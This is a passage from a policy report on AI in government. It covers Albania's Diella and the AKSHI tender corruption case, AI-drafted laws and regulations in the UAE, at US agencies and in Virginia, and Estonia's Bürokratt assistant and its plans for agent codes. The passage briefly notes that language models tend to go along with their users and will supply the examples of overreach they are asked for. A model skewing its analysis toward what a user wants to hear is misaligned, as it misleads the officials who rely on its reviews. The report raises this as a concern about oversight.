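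Rama also defended the existing system with figures. Contracts that officials negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administration, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

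These figures suggest that Albania made real progress without Diella by opening more contracts to competition, but they are a poor measure of whether that competition is honest. A tender with one real bidder and two sham ones counts as having three bidders, so such rigging would improve the single-bidder figure.

#### The 83 assistants

Rama said in Berlin in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one AI assistant for each deputy of his Socialist Party. Each assistant would follow parliamentary sessions, keep a record for its deputy and suggest whom to answer in debate. Rama expected the assistants to be ready by the end of 2026.

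Summarising a debate is level 1 work, and suggesting a reply is level 2. Neither task would give an assistant a vote or a role in a tender. The assistants could still make the governing party more uniform if all 83 of its deputies received the same suggestions from a system the prime minister's government controls. The assistants are best treated as only announced until there is evidence that deputies use them.

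### The prosecution of AKSHI's former leaders

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, SPAK, obtained measures against eight people in a large corruption case over tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. A court placed AKSHI's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and a deputy director under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's purchases, and accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading it.

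The online encyclopedia article *AKSHI public procurement scandal* counts at least twelve allegedly rigged procedures. Diella's development is not among them, as the previous chapter noted. Police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August 2026, after prosecutors had sought him for months (Tirana Times, 2026). In September, several of the accused asked the Supreme Court to release seized assets, according to Ora News' *GRUPI AKSHI KËRKON PRONAT!*.

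The allegations remain unproven. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, from 12 October 2026, describes Karçanaj as the former director, still under investigation and required to report to the authorities.

The alleged methods show which steps of a tender an AI scorer could protect under Rama's plan. Prosecutors suspect that tender criteria favoured certain companies, and an AI system that scored bids against those criteria would have ranked those companies first. Prosecutors also accuse businessmen of taking part in tenders as sham competitors, which a scorer looking at one bid at a time would probably miss.

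SPAK's most serious allegation, as reported by Tirana Times, is that members of the group used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw complaints, some of which could have changed the ranking of the bids. Scoring software cannot prevent that. The automatic suspension in the 2024 amendments might even make it easier to hide, if withdrawing a complaint lifts the suspension before anybody asks why the firm withdrew. A simple safeguard would be to have an investigator contact every firm that withdraws a complaint.

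An AI scorer would help most against pressure on the evaluators. Alfapress, a local news site, reports that intercepted calls show outsiders using the head of AKSHI to steer some tenders worth millions of euros. If the evaluators had needed to explain why their ranking differed from an AI system's, they would have found it harder to follow such instructions unnoticed. But this safeguard would require a system that the head of the agency could not adjust.

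Diella's present form gives AKSHI, the agency that runs the tender software, a conflict of interest. AKSHI is also a large buyer of technology, and it buys from the firms whose bids the software scores. It is unelected and, as Nicole Anliker notes in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reports directly to the prime minister. The conflict would remain even if AKSHI's new managers were entirely honest, so another body should hold the software's settings and logs.

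### What AI can do against corruption

There is still a serious argument for using AI in tenders. Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister*, a summary of a New York Times report, gives its simplest form, which is that AI has no personal interests and no relatives. A model will not award a contract to help a family member or to get a job with the winner. It can also read every bid in full, which a tired commission may not do, and apply the same questions to each.

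People with relatives and interests still choose the model, the criteria and the data, which weakens the argument. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to prefer the firms that won through hidden corruption. It would then repeat the old results and make them look impartial. Removing the tenders that prosecutors have identified as rigged would help, but the undetected ones would remain in the data.

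Brazil's model is more modest. The Office of the Comptroller General, the federal government's internal auditor, developed Alice, a system named after the Portuguese acronym for an analyser of tenders, contracts and notices. Alice checks newly published tender documents for signs of risk and alerts auditors, who decide whether to investigate. Brojka describes it as detecting fraud and managing risk in real time. Because the tenders are still open, auditors can ask a buyer to correct a suspicious requirement before any money is spent.

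Alice is at level 2 and does not award contracts. A hypothetical example shows why that is sensible. If 50 of 1,000 tenders were rigged, a system that flagged 80 per cent of the rigged tenders and 10 per cent of the honest ones would produce 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alerts would be right. It would still help auditors, who could find 40 rigged tenders by examining 135 files instead of 1,000. But if the system cancelled the flagged tenders on its own, it would cancel 95 honest ones and miss ten rigged ones.

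A system's position in government matters as much as its level. An auditor built Alice to examine other bodies' purchases, whereas Diella comes from an agency that makes purchases itself. Alice does not require a government to trust its own buying software, and neither do the similar arrangements that Brojka mentions elsewhere in Europe. Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI in its audits, and Spanish citizens and academics developed an early-warning system for potentially corrupt tenders.

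Such a system could have been useful against some of the methods alleged at AKSHI. Software that compares many tenders can flag cases where the same firms keep bidding together and the same one always wins, or where a specification matches only one product. Albania could build this without changing who awards contracts, and could measure its value by counting how many alerts led auditors to a real problem.

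### Where the EU AI Act applies

If Albania joins the EU, its government will have to apply the EU AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, fall on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, does not include public procurement.

Brojka points to the Act's entry on essential services, which covers evaluations of creditworthiness, and suggests that a procurement tool performing this task would be high-risk. But the entry refers only to the creditworthiness of natural persons. Most bidders are companies, so checking their finances would normally fall outside it. A tool that assessed a self-employed bidder's personal credit might be covered.

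The Act also exempts some systems that appear to be on the list, for instance if they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. Brojka discusses these exemptions at length, but a tool that ranks companies' bids generally doesn't need one because it isn't on the list. Other parts of the Act can still apply. For example, a chatbot that answers suppliers' questions must usually make clear that it is a machine.

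EU data protection law leaves a similar gap. Its restriction on solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice applied to Schufa's credit scores, protects individuals, not companies. A firm that lost a contract because of an AI system's score would have to rely mainly on procurement law, which requires equal treatment, published criteria and a way to challenge the award. Albania would therefore do well to write rules for AI scoring into its procurement law, including who reviews the scores and what a losing bidder may see.

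## Drafting and reviewing laws and regulations

Legislatures pass statutes, and ministries or agencies usually fill in the details with regulations, which also bind the public. Governments have begun to use AI to help with both. The UAE is building a system meant to cover the whole life of a law, while US agencies have tried AI on narrower tasks, such as picking regulations to repeal, writing new ones and sorting the public's comments.

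None of these systems can enact a law or regulation, but a draft may determine much of what a parliament, cabinet or agency head later adopts.

### What AI can do at each stage

Suppose a transport ministry wants fishing boats to carry better life rafts. Its staff first look for existing rules that conflict with the plan, such as a regulation that sets a different raft size for the same boats. A language model with access to the full text of the law can compare thousands of provisions and list the likely conflicts. It can then propose amendments to the existing regulation and draft the new one and the ministry's explanation of it.

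Estimating a rule's effects requires assumptions as well as arithmetic. If 4,000 boats each need a €1,500 life raft, the rule will cost owners €6 million, but only if they all comply. A model can find the prices and calculate the total, but somebody has to decide what to assume about compliance and how many lives the rafts would save.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares a language model to a diligent junior employee whose work a manager must review. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that the rule fits all relevant decisions.

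| Task | What AI produces | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding conflicts | A list of provisions that clash | Read each listed pair; finding a missed conflict takes a full search |
| Proposing amendments | Changes to existing text | Compare them with the statute and with other rules that refer to the same text |
| Drafting | The rule and the reasons for it | Read both against the sources; omissions are harder to spot than errors |
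| Estimating effects | Expected costs and benefits | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions, then compare it with later results |
| Sorting comments | Groups and summaries of arguments | Compare them with people's own reading of the comments |

Agencies already use AI to sort public comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to label each commenter as for, against or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report. These labels are of limited use because a comment period is not a vote. US agencies must respond to significant comments, and one engineer who shows that a newly required raft does not fit on small boats can matter more than 10,000 identical letters.

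If 60 of 20,000 comments made points like the engineer's, a tool that misfiled all 60 and sorted the rest correctly would still be 99.7 per cent accurate. A random sample of 500 comments would contain one or two of the 60 on average, so a spot check could easily miss the failure. Ascher suggests running the model on the comments from past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. Staff could also check whether the model picks up the comments they have independently judged significant.

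### The UAE's Regulatory Intelligence Office

On 14 April 2025 the UAE cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system for it to use. The system would use a database linking federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that the system would also track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, and send the cabinet proposed amendments.

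An AI system that links laws to rulings and public services could be useful even if it doesn't draft laws. For example, a law might give tenants 30 days to appeal against an eviction, while the online form stops accepting appeals after 14. A system with access to the law, the form and a series of rejected appeals could flag the mismatch, which nobody would notice by reading the law alone.

#### The 70 per cent figure

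The UAE government said it expected AI to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. This was a forecast for a system it had not yet built, and it came with no published method or pilot result. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) reported instead that the system would "automate 70% of lawmaking", which is a different claim. The General Secretariat, the cabinet's administrative office, was vaguer in May 2025. It expected the legislative cycle to shrink "from months to weeks", according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

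Faster drafting alone is unlikely to save the forecast 70 per cent of the time it takes to make a law. If a law takes ten months, with four for research and drafting and six for consultation and approval, software that did the research and drafting instantly would save 40 per cent. To save 70 per cent, the government would also have to cut consultation and approval from six months to three. It could test the forecast by publishing how long each stage took for laws of similar difficulty made with and without the system.

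#### The white paper

In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The General Secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, an AI company majority-owned by Abu Dhabi's G42. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* also announces a strategic partnership with the government. Both firms sell services of this kind, so the white paper is better evidence of what the government wants than of what the technology can do.

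Its central idea is a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin". A digital twin is a live computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine, that engineers can use to test changes. The UAE's version would contain the country's laws, regulations and case law, including those of financial free zones with their own legal systems. Officials could ask how a planned law would interact with existing ones. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) adds that the twin would simulate a law's social and economic impact in real time.

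Current models can readily compare legal texts, but simulating a society is much harder because people change their behaviour to get around new rules. A landlord who faces a rent cap, for example, may sell the flat or charge for the furniture. A simulation that left out such responses could make a bad law look good. The government could check for this by recording the simulation's predictions before a law takes effect and comparing them with the results a year later.

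Under the white paper's rule for human control, "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", AI assists legislators and a person makes the decision at every critical point. The law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, reports that AI would draft within limits set by people. The white paper also puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", which fits poorly with the government's earlier emphasis on speed.

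How much humans review depends on which points count as critical. If the system found 400 possible conflicts and ranked them, a minister might decide on the top 20 and never see the rest. The white paper also mentions "local adjustments" to existing legislation, which officials might review less carefully because they sound minor. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) recommended making human review at each stage a legal requirement, which a white paper cannot do.

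The General Secretariat's May 2025 presentation included a planned function beyond drafting, "immediately enforcing" laws through direct connections to government databases. If a new law limited the number of delivery motorcycles a company could register, the registration database could start rejecting applications the same day. People would have approved the law, but nobody would review the individual rejections, so enforcement would be at level 4 on the authority scale, compared with level 2 or 3 for drafting.

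#### What the system has produced

The UAE overhauled most of its federal law before it had such a system, so the overhaul is little evidence of what the AI can do. At Davos, Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the General Secretariat, said that the country had updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation and was "currently developing" the AI system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

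Neither Al Hammadi's account nor the government's summary of the white paper names a law or amendment that the system drafted, and an outsider could hardly identify one from its wording. Such drafting will be harder to trace if the separate Cabinet AI Adviser System also recommends changes to legislation. The government could solve this by publishing a short note with each law that lists the provisions that began as AI proposals and what people changed in them.

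### DOGE's tool for repealing regulations

The most ambitious US plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration that Elon Musk led until May 2025. In July 2025 The Washington Post published a DOGE presentation about an AI tool that would review some 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those no longer required by law. DOGE expected agencies to eliminate about 100,000 regulations by January 2026. According to the presentation, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool for "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" (quoted in *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations*, a Guardian article on the Post's story, archived by News Sniffer).

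A HUD employee told the Post that DOGE's AI tool had misread the law in several places and faulted regulations whose wording was correct (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*).

HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained from the department, describes how the SweetREX software works and includes instructions for staff. For each section of a regulation, the software fetches the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority. A language model then judges whether a statute requires the section, and enters its answer and a recommendation in a spreadsheet. Policy staff mark each recommendation "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". The software then uses the completed spreadsheet to draft a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment, and a direct final rule, a faster route for uncontroversial changes. Lawyers edit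 the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

After a comment period, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft within minutes. Choosing among the arguments carries a legal risk, because an agency has to answer a significant objection even if its staff would prefer to leave it out.

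#### Required and authorised

The tool mainly checks whether a statute requires a regulation, which is a poor test of whether the regulation is lawful. Congress often authorises an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one. For example, a statute might require HUD to keep subsidised flats safe but let the department decide whether to require smoke alarms, window guards or both. HUD could then lawfully adopt a section on window guards that no statute requires.

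Several of the guide's nine criteria are legal, such as whether a regulation goes beyond the statute. Others are matters of policy, such as whether its costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, or whether it impedes innovation. A new government can legitimately change these policy choices, but an official who sees "NO" in a column headed "Statutorily Required" may take it for a legal finding.

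Missing citations can also cause errors. Regulations often don't cite every statute that supports them, as Virginia officials found in a similar review. If the tool fetches only the cited statutes, a section that relies on an uncited one will appear to have no legal basis. Reviewers could catch this error only if they already knew about the uncited statute.

#### Deletion as the default

The guide tells reviewers to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". To accept a deletion, staff choose "agree" from a menu. To keep a section that the tool has marked for deletion, they must write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, but they need only one sentence to delete a section that the tool would keep.

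The presentation repeatedly states that agency teams make all the decisions. Formally they do, and the tool stays at level 3, but agreeing to a deletion takes the least work. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same sections, with deletion as the default for one group and keeping as the default for the other. The difference in deletions would measure the effect of the form.

DOGE's estimates of the time saved are also doubtful. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports an estimate that analysing more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. The 36-hour figure allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, too little time for anyone to read one. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to publish quickly. The tool might still save a lot of time, but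 DOGE's presentation did not measure how much.

#### What came of it

The mass repeal had not happened by early 2026. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the White House had not yet received the large number of submissions expected, and the proposal's fate was unknown. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had written or repealed any rule on the tool's recommendation, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses did not list the tool. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool.

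Democracy Forward has sued several agencies for records. It says one suit, against HUD and the State Department, concerns, among other things, how agencies use AI to rewrite or repeal regulations. Having to sue for basic facts is a weakness, because people who comment on a proposed repeal could argue against it better if they knew how the agency had chosen that regulation.

### Gemini at the Transportation Department

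The Transportation Department has also used AI to write new rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

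More than 100 employees watched a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and asked the audience for a topic. Gemini then produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legally binding part, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter was not very worried about errors because staff would correct them.

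One employee remembered the presenter describing most of what goes into a rule's preamble as "word salad". A US agency uses the preamble to explain its choices and answer objections, and a court that reviews the rule will look there for the agency's reasons. If Gemini writes a plausible reason that no official relied on, the department may have to defend an argument that its own experts don't believe. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law quoted by Ascher, said, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

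The plan also depends on experienced reviewers, and the department has fewer of them. ProPublica found that the department had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net of new hires, since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. A lawyer who has worked on pipeline safety for 20 years may notice that a draft leaves out a type of valve, which a reviewer without that experience would probably miss.

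It is unclear how much of this the department has put into practice. An employee briefed on the matter said it had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking Guidance and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out internal rulemaking procedures that the department rescinded in 2021 and restored in April 2026, and a draft produced in 20 minutes still has to go through them.

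Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the department wants language models to make decisions, not just support the people who make them. This overstates the models' legal role, since an official must still sign and publish the rule, but it may be accurate about their practical influence. The department could settle the question by publishing the first Gemini draft of a rule next to the final version, which would show what its staff had changed.

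### Virginia's review

Virginia is the best-documented case, and a more encouraging one. On 11 July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a pilot in which AI agents would look for unnecessary regulations (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*, 2025). The contractor was Vulcan Technologies, a start-up about a month old when it won the contract in May. A co-founder told Route Fifty that the company had bid a tenth of what the consultancy Deloitte did (*Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations*, 2025).

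Vulcan put the state's regulations, statutes and court decisions into one database. Its agents match each regulation with the statute that authorizes it, and note whether the legislature wrote the requirement or left the matter to the agency. DOGE's yes-or-no question obscures this distinction. The agents might find, for example, that an agency charges a $300 fine under a repealed provision while the current statute sets the fine at $200. An official can check such a finding in minutes by reading the two texts.

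Most of Virginia's reported regulatory streamlining predates its use of AI. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) says that the state streamlined 35.7 per cent of its regulatory requirements in four years. The figure was 26.8 per cent when the AI pilot began, and agencies used AI tools only in the second half of 2025. AI can therefore account for at most 8.9 percentage points of the total, and probably much less, because the ordinary review continued at the same time.

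The office counts anything that a regulated person must or must not do as a requirement, and it gave agencies partial credit for relaxing one. When Virginia cut the mandatory training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, the responsible board got credit for removing a third of the requirement. Two agencies, for housing and for roads, account for 92,010 (77 per cent) of the 119,784 requirements that the state counts as cut. More than 57,000 came from outside documents, such as technical standards, that regulations had incorporated by reference. Agencies were no longer enforcing some of these documents, so removing them changed little in practice.

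The pilot is more informative about review capacity, because the software produced proposals faster than people could deal with them. The vendor's software scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and suggested that most could be 10 to 50 per cent shorter. Many agencies wanted to act on the suggestions but told the office they had too little time. A tool for identifying requirements in the incorporated documents also came too late for staff to process them all before Youngkin's term ended in January 2026.

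The office also acknowledged errors. Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes that support them and almost never cite federal law. Without full citations, the software has to search all of Virginia and federal law, which is slow and prone to false positives. The office recommended that agencies complete the citations, which would improve almost any later AI review and help human readers.

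Virginia law already required agencies to reconsider every regulation every four years, but the office reports that many had skipped the review or just declared that their rules were still necessary. A tool with some false positives may still be better than a human review that nobody carries out, as long as officials treat its findings as leads to check.

### The power of the first draft

Drafters had influence long before language models. Ministers rely on civil servants to write the text, and lobbyists offer legislators ready-made bills because people tend to edit a draft rather than start again. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out a simple model of this agenda-setting power in 1978, and a version of it shows why the time available for review matters so much.

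Suppose the law requires ten safety inspections a year, and the responsible official thinks 30 would be best and considers too many as bad as too few. If the official can only accept or reject a draft, they will accept any number from 10 to 50, because even 50 is no further from 30 than the current ten. If the official can also rewrite the draft, and considers the time and effort of doing so as bad as being five inspections away from the ideal, they will accept only drafts between 25 and 35 and rewrite the rest. The effort of rewriting therefore determines the drafter's freedom, which here shrinks from a range of 40 inspections to a range of ten.

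The outcome also depends on what happens if the official does not respond. If the whole requirement then disappeared, the official who could not rewrite the text would accept anything up to 60 inspections, since to that official 60 is no worse than none. DOGE's guide changed the default in a similar way inside the agency. A regulation stays in force until the agency lawfully repeals it, but in the spreadsheet a deletion could go forward unless a reviewer objected.

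When a language model drafts or reviews rules, the people who write its instructions and choose its sources gain discretion over the result, even if the model has no goals of its own. Hundreds of civil servants drafting rules have varied habits and opinions, so some of their errors cancel out, but a single prompt applied to 200,000 regulations repeats the same slant each time. Models also tend to go along with their users, which makes the problem worse because a model asked for examples of overreach is likely to supply them. Ascher recommends asking for counterarguments before a conclusion and giving reviewers the prompts along with the output.

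Ascher also proposes that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. If an agency has ten lawyers with 20 hours a week each for review, and each draft takes 40 hours to check, it could produce five drafts a week, however many the model could write. The limit is sensible but conflicts with the reason many agencies want AI. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, said of keeping a human in the loop, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring. Such controls can stop an agent from opening the wrong file, but they aren't a way to judge whether a draft regulation is wise.

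### Quick enactment and public reasons

How much damage an error in a draft does depends on the legal system. In the UAE, the cabinet prepares federal bills, and the Federal National Council, half of whose members are appointed, debates them. The Council can propose changes but cannot block a law that the president and the Supreme Council of the emirates' rulers support. In urgent cases when the Supreme Council is not in session, the president and the cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law. A proposal from the Regulatory Intelligence Office could therefore become binding after only a few people had examined it.

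To make a rule, a US agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the significant ones and give reasons. Anyone the rule harms can generally challenge it in court. Repeals also require reasons, and in 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the department had not adequately explained it. In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI on similar grounds, according to SEJ. An agency must show reasoned decision-making, and generally no one can explain how a language model reached its conclusion.

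That difficulty is manageable if the model only assists officials. Judges do not ask how a junior lawyer thought up a memo, and an agency can defend a rule by pointing to evidence and to reasons that its officials understood and accepted. Its defence is much weaker if the officials never examined the point in dispute. The law therefore gives agencies a practical reason to keep reviewers who actually examine the drafts, which the white paper's promise of human control does not do by itself.

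The slower process can delay corrections. If the life-raft rule specified the wrong size, a US agency might need another round of notice and comment to fix it, while the UAE cabinet could act within weeks. The UAE's plan to monitor laws after they take effect suits a government that can amend them quickly. The plan would work much better if the government also published the monitoring results and boat owners could complain without fear, because the system can only correct problems recorded in its database.

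American safeguards can also weaken without any change to the statute. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without notice and comment, using an exception for "good cause". If an AI tool wrongly found that a regulation lacked legal authority, an agency could then repeal it without receiving the comments that might have exposed the mistake. When agencies do take comments, they may use software to write the proposal, sort the comments and draft the replies, while some commenters use AI to write theirs. Justin Ubert, a Transportation Department official, predicted at a January 2026 conference that people would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

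Courts and the public need records to tell whether an official or a model made a choice. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 that federal recordkeeping rules do not apply to AI use for "personal convenience". If an official's private exchange with a chatbot about a draft rule counted as such use, a judge might never learn of it. DOGE's slides mention a prompt of more than 8,000 words, but the released pages show only its nine criteria. A slide on the threshold that regulations had to meet shows only its title and a reference to the exemption that lets agencies withhold internal deliberations.

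## Assistants that answer the public and carry out transactions

Public offices have used chatbots for years to answer practical questions about the law, such as which form to file or how long someone has to appeal. Language models have made these chatbots far better at understanding the questions. A few governments also let an assistant complete the transaction, so that a resident who asks for a certificate receives it shortly afterwards.

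Estonia's plan for a single assistant covering all public services is more ambitious than Ukraine's, but so far the Estonian assistant mainly gives information. Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, launched more than five years after Estonia published its plan and offers only a handful of services, but it has already issued thousands of official documents.

### Estonia's Bürokratt

The name Bürokratt combines "bureaucrat" with *kratt*, a servant creature in Estonian folklore and the government's nickname for AI. The project's vision paper came out on 24 February 2020. According to OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in its AI policy database, the plan was a network of public and private AI applications that users would experience as a single channel and could also use by voice.

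França (2026) describes how Bürokratt developed in *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. The developers tested an early version in 2020 and 2021 and officially launched the first version in 2022. From 2023, Bürokratt grew into a network of chatbots on the websites of different agencies. A roadmap for the end of 2025 included a language model with retrieval-augmented generation and a central classifier that would let the separate chatbots communicate securely.

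Suppose an Estonian living in Spain types that her passport expires in March and asks what to do. In this design, the classifier first picks the responsible agency. The Police and Border Guard Board issues passports, but the Foreign Ministry runs the embassy where she may want to collect hers. A classifier typically gives each agency a score, and if two scores are close, the software can ask her a follow-up question. It then searches the chosen agency's texts for passages about applying from abroad, and the language model writes an answer from them. If the search finds nothing useful, a staff member takes over.

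Errors add up at each step. Suppose the classifier picks the right agency for 95 per cent of questions, the search finds the right text for 90 per cent of those, and the model answers 95 per cent of the remainder correctly. Only about 81 per cent of questions get through all three steps (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81). Out of 1,000 people, about 188 would need a member of staff, but the software hands over only the failures it detects. If it detects two-thirds of them, about 125 people reach a human and 63 get a wrong answer that looks like a right one.

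The public figures are not detailed enough to replace these invented percentages with real ones. According to the OECD entry, 22 "public-sector service environments" were using Bürokratt in March 2026, with positive effects in most of them. These may belong to fewer than 22 agencies, since one agency can run several websites. The project also monitors how many questions Bürokratt answers correctly, but the entry does not give the result. Estonia should publish that number together with the share of questions that go to staff, because a chatbot can easily appear more capable by guessing more and handing over fewer questions.

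#### The plan and the working system

The Information System Authority (RIA) develops Bürokratt. RIA's page *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in June 2026, describes it as an assistant that understands everyday Estonian, helps people find information about public services and refers them to a customer service representative when it cannot help. This is level 1 on the authority scale, the same as Diella's work on the e-Albania portal. The woman in Spain would learn how to renew her passport, but she would still have to apply for the renewal herself.

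The OECD entry attributes the slow pace partly to caution. Public systems have to meet high standards of security and data protection, and the entry cites the principle "measure ten times, cut once". Another likely reason is that Estonia's online services were already good. A resident who can renew a passport on a website in ten minutes gains less from a chatbot than one who would otherwise queue at an office.

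The plan has also changed. França reports that after 2026, each institution or policy area is meant to have its own personalised AI agent, working in a cooperative network with a language model adapted to Estonian. This might still feel like one assistant to the user, but each institution would control its own agent, making it easier to tell who is responsible for what the agent does.

#### Citizens as users

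França mainly asks how democratically legitimate the Bürokratt project is. The thesis uses a framework from the political scientists Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing, who ask how firmly a network of organisations is tied to elected politicians, the members of participating groups, the citizens of the territory and democratic rules. França applied it to public documents about Bürokratt from 2020 to 2025, including strategies, technical reports, newspaper articles and academic studies.

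The ties to elected politicians were strongest, because ministers sponsored the project and national AI strategies included it. The ties to outside organisations and citizens were weaker. The documents describe outside organisations mainly as technical partners or adopters, and rarely as representatives of their members. They describe citizens as people who will benefit from better services, and much less often as people who could contest or change how the system works.

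A chatbot that answers questions about passports seems to need hardly any more democratic control than a leaflet or a call centre, as long as people can easily reach an official instead. The need for control seems greater if agencies cut their phone lines and the chatbot becomes the main way to contact them. A parent who reads an incorrect answer in the chat saying she does not qualify for an allowance may never apply, and would then have no decision to appeal.

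The thesis relies on public documents, so it shows more about how officials describe citizens than about what happens after someone complains. RIA could easily address part of the criticism by adding a button for reporting wrong answers and publishing a list of the answers it has corrected.

### Agents that act for residents

In May 2026 RIA also began Aruait ("Reason Reserve"), a two-year, €1 million project to prepare for assistants that do more. The invitation to its launch, RIA's *Aruait Info Day* (2026), promised "the world’s first sovereign governance layer for public-sector AI agents". The project page, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, describes a more modest plan of analysis, common requirements and a test of one complete service process, and leaves the detailed architecture open.

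Aruait mostly deals with agents that work for residents and companies, and with how public bodies should treat them. RIA wants agencies to distinguish between reading information, taking an action, and getting a person's approval or signature. A father might let his agent read his address in the population register and fill in a kindergarten application. Under RIA's principles, the agent would need separate permission to submit the application, and even with that permission, the father might still have to sign it.

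He should also be able to withdraw the permission. If he withdraws it on Tuesday, the agent can take no further steps, but an application it submitted on Monday would presumably stand until he cancels it. The kindergarten office therefore needs a record of what the agent did and what authority it had at the time. Estonia already has some of the necessary parts, including electronic identity cards, a secure data exchange called X-tee, and Pääsuke, a system for checking whether one person may represent another. Agencies can use these to verify a person or an organisation, but they still need a way to verify software that acts on behalf of either.

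An agent like the father's has no official authority, however independently it works, because it exercises his rights, not the state's powers. It therefore falls outside the authority scale. But if an agency also automates its side, the father's agent could apply and the agency's software could refuse without any human looking at the case.

#### The agent code

The Estonian government is working on how a person gives an agent authority. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a unique "agent code". The code is meant to distinguish a person's own actions from those of an agent and to link the agent's actions to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

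Estonia's government first wanted to let companies as well as individuals register AI agents, and to allow several agents per person. It has since limited the plan to one agent per individual, and will see how the system works before expanding it. Experts still warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

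Even if a person has registered a code, a website may be unable to tell them apart from an agent using their login details. A fraudster has no reason to register one. Even for honest users, the code would identify the person an agent works for but would not prove that this person approved a particular step. Teige calls this the harder question, and Aruait's permission checks would have to resolve it. The code could still help an honest user show later that the agent, not the user, had filed a mistaken form.

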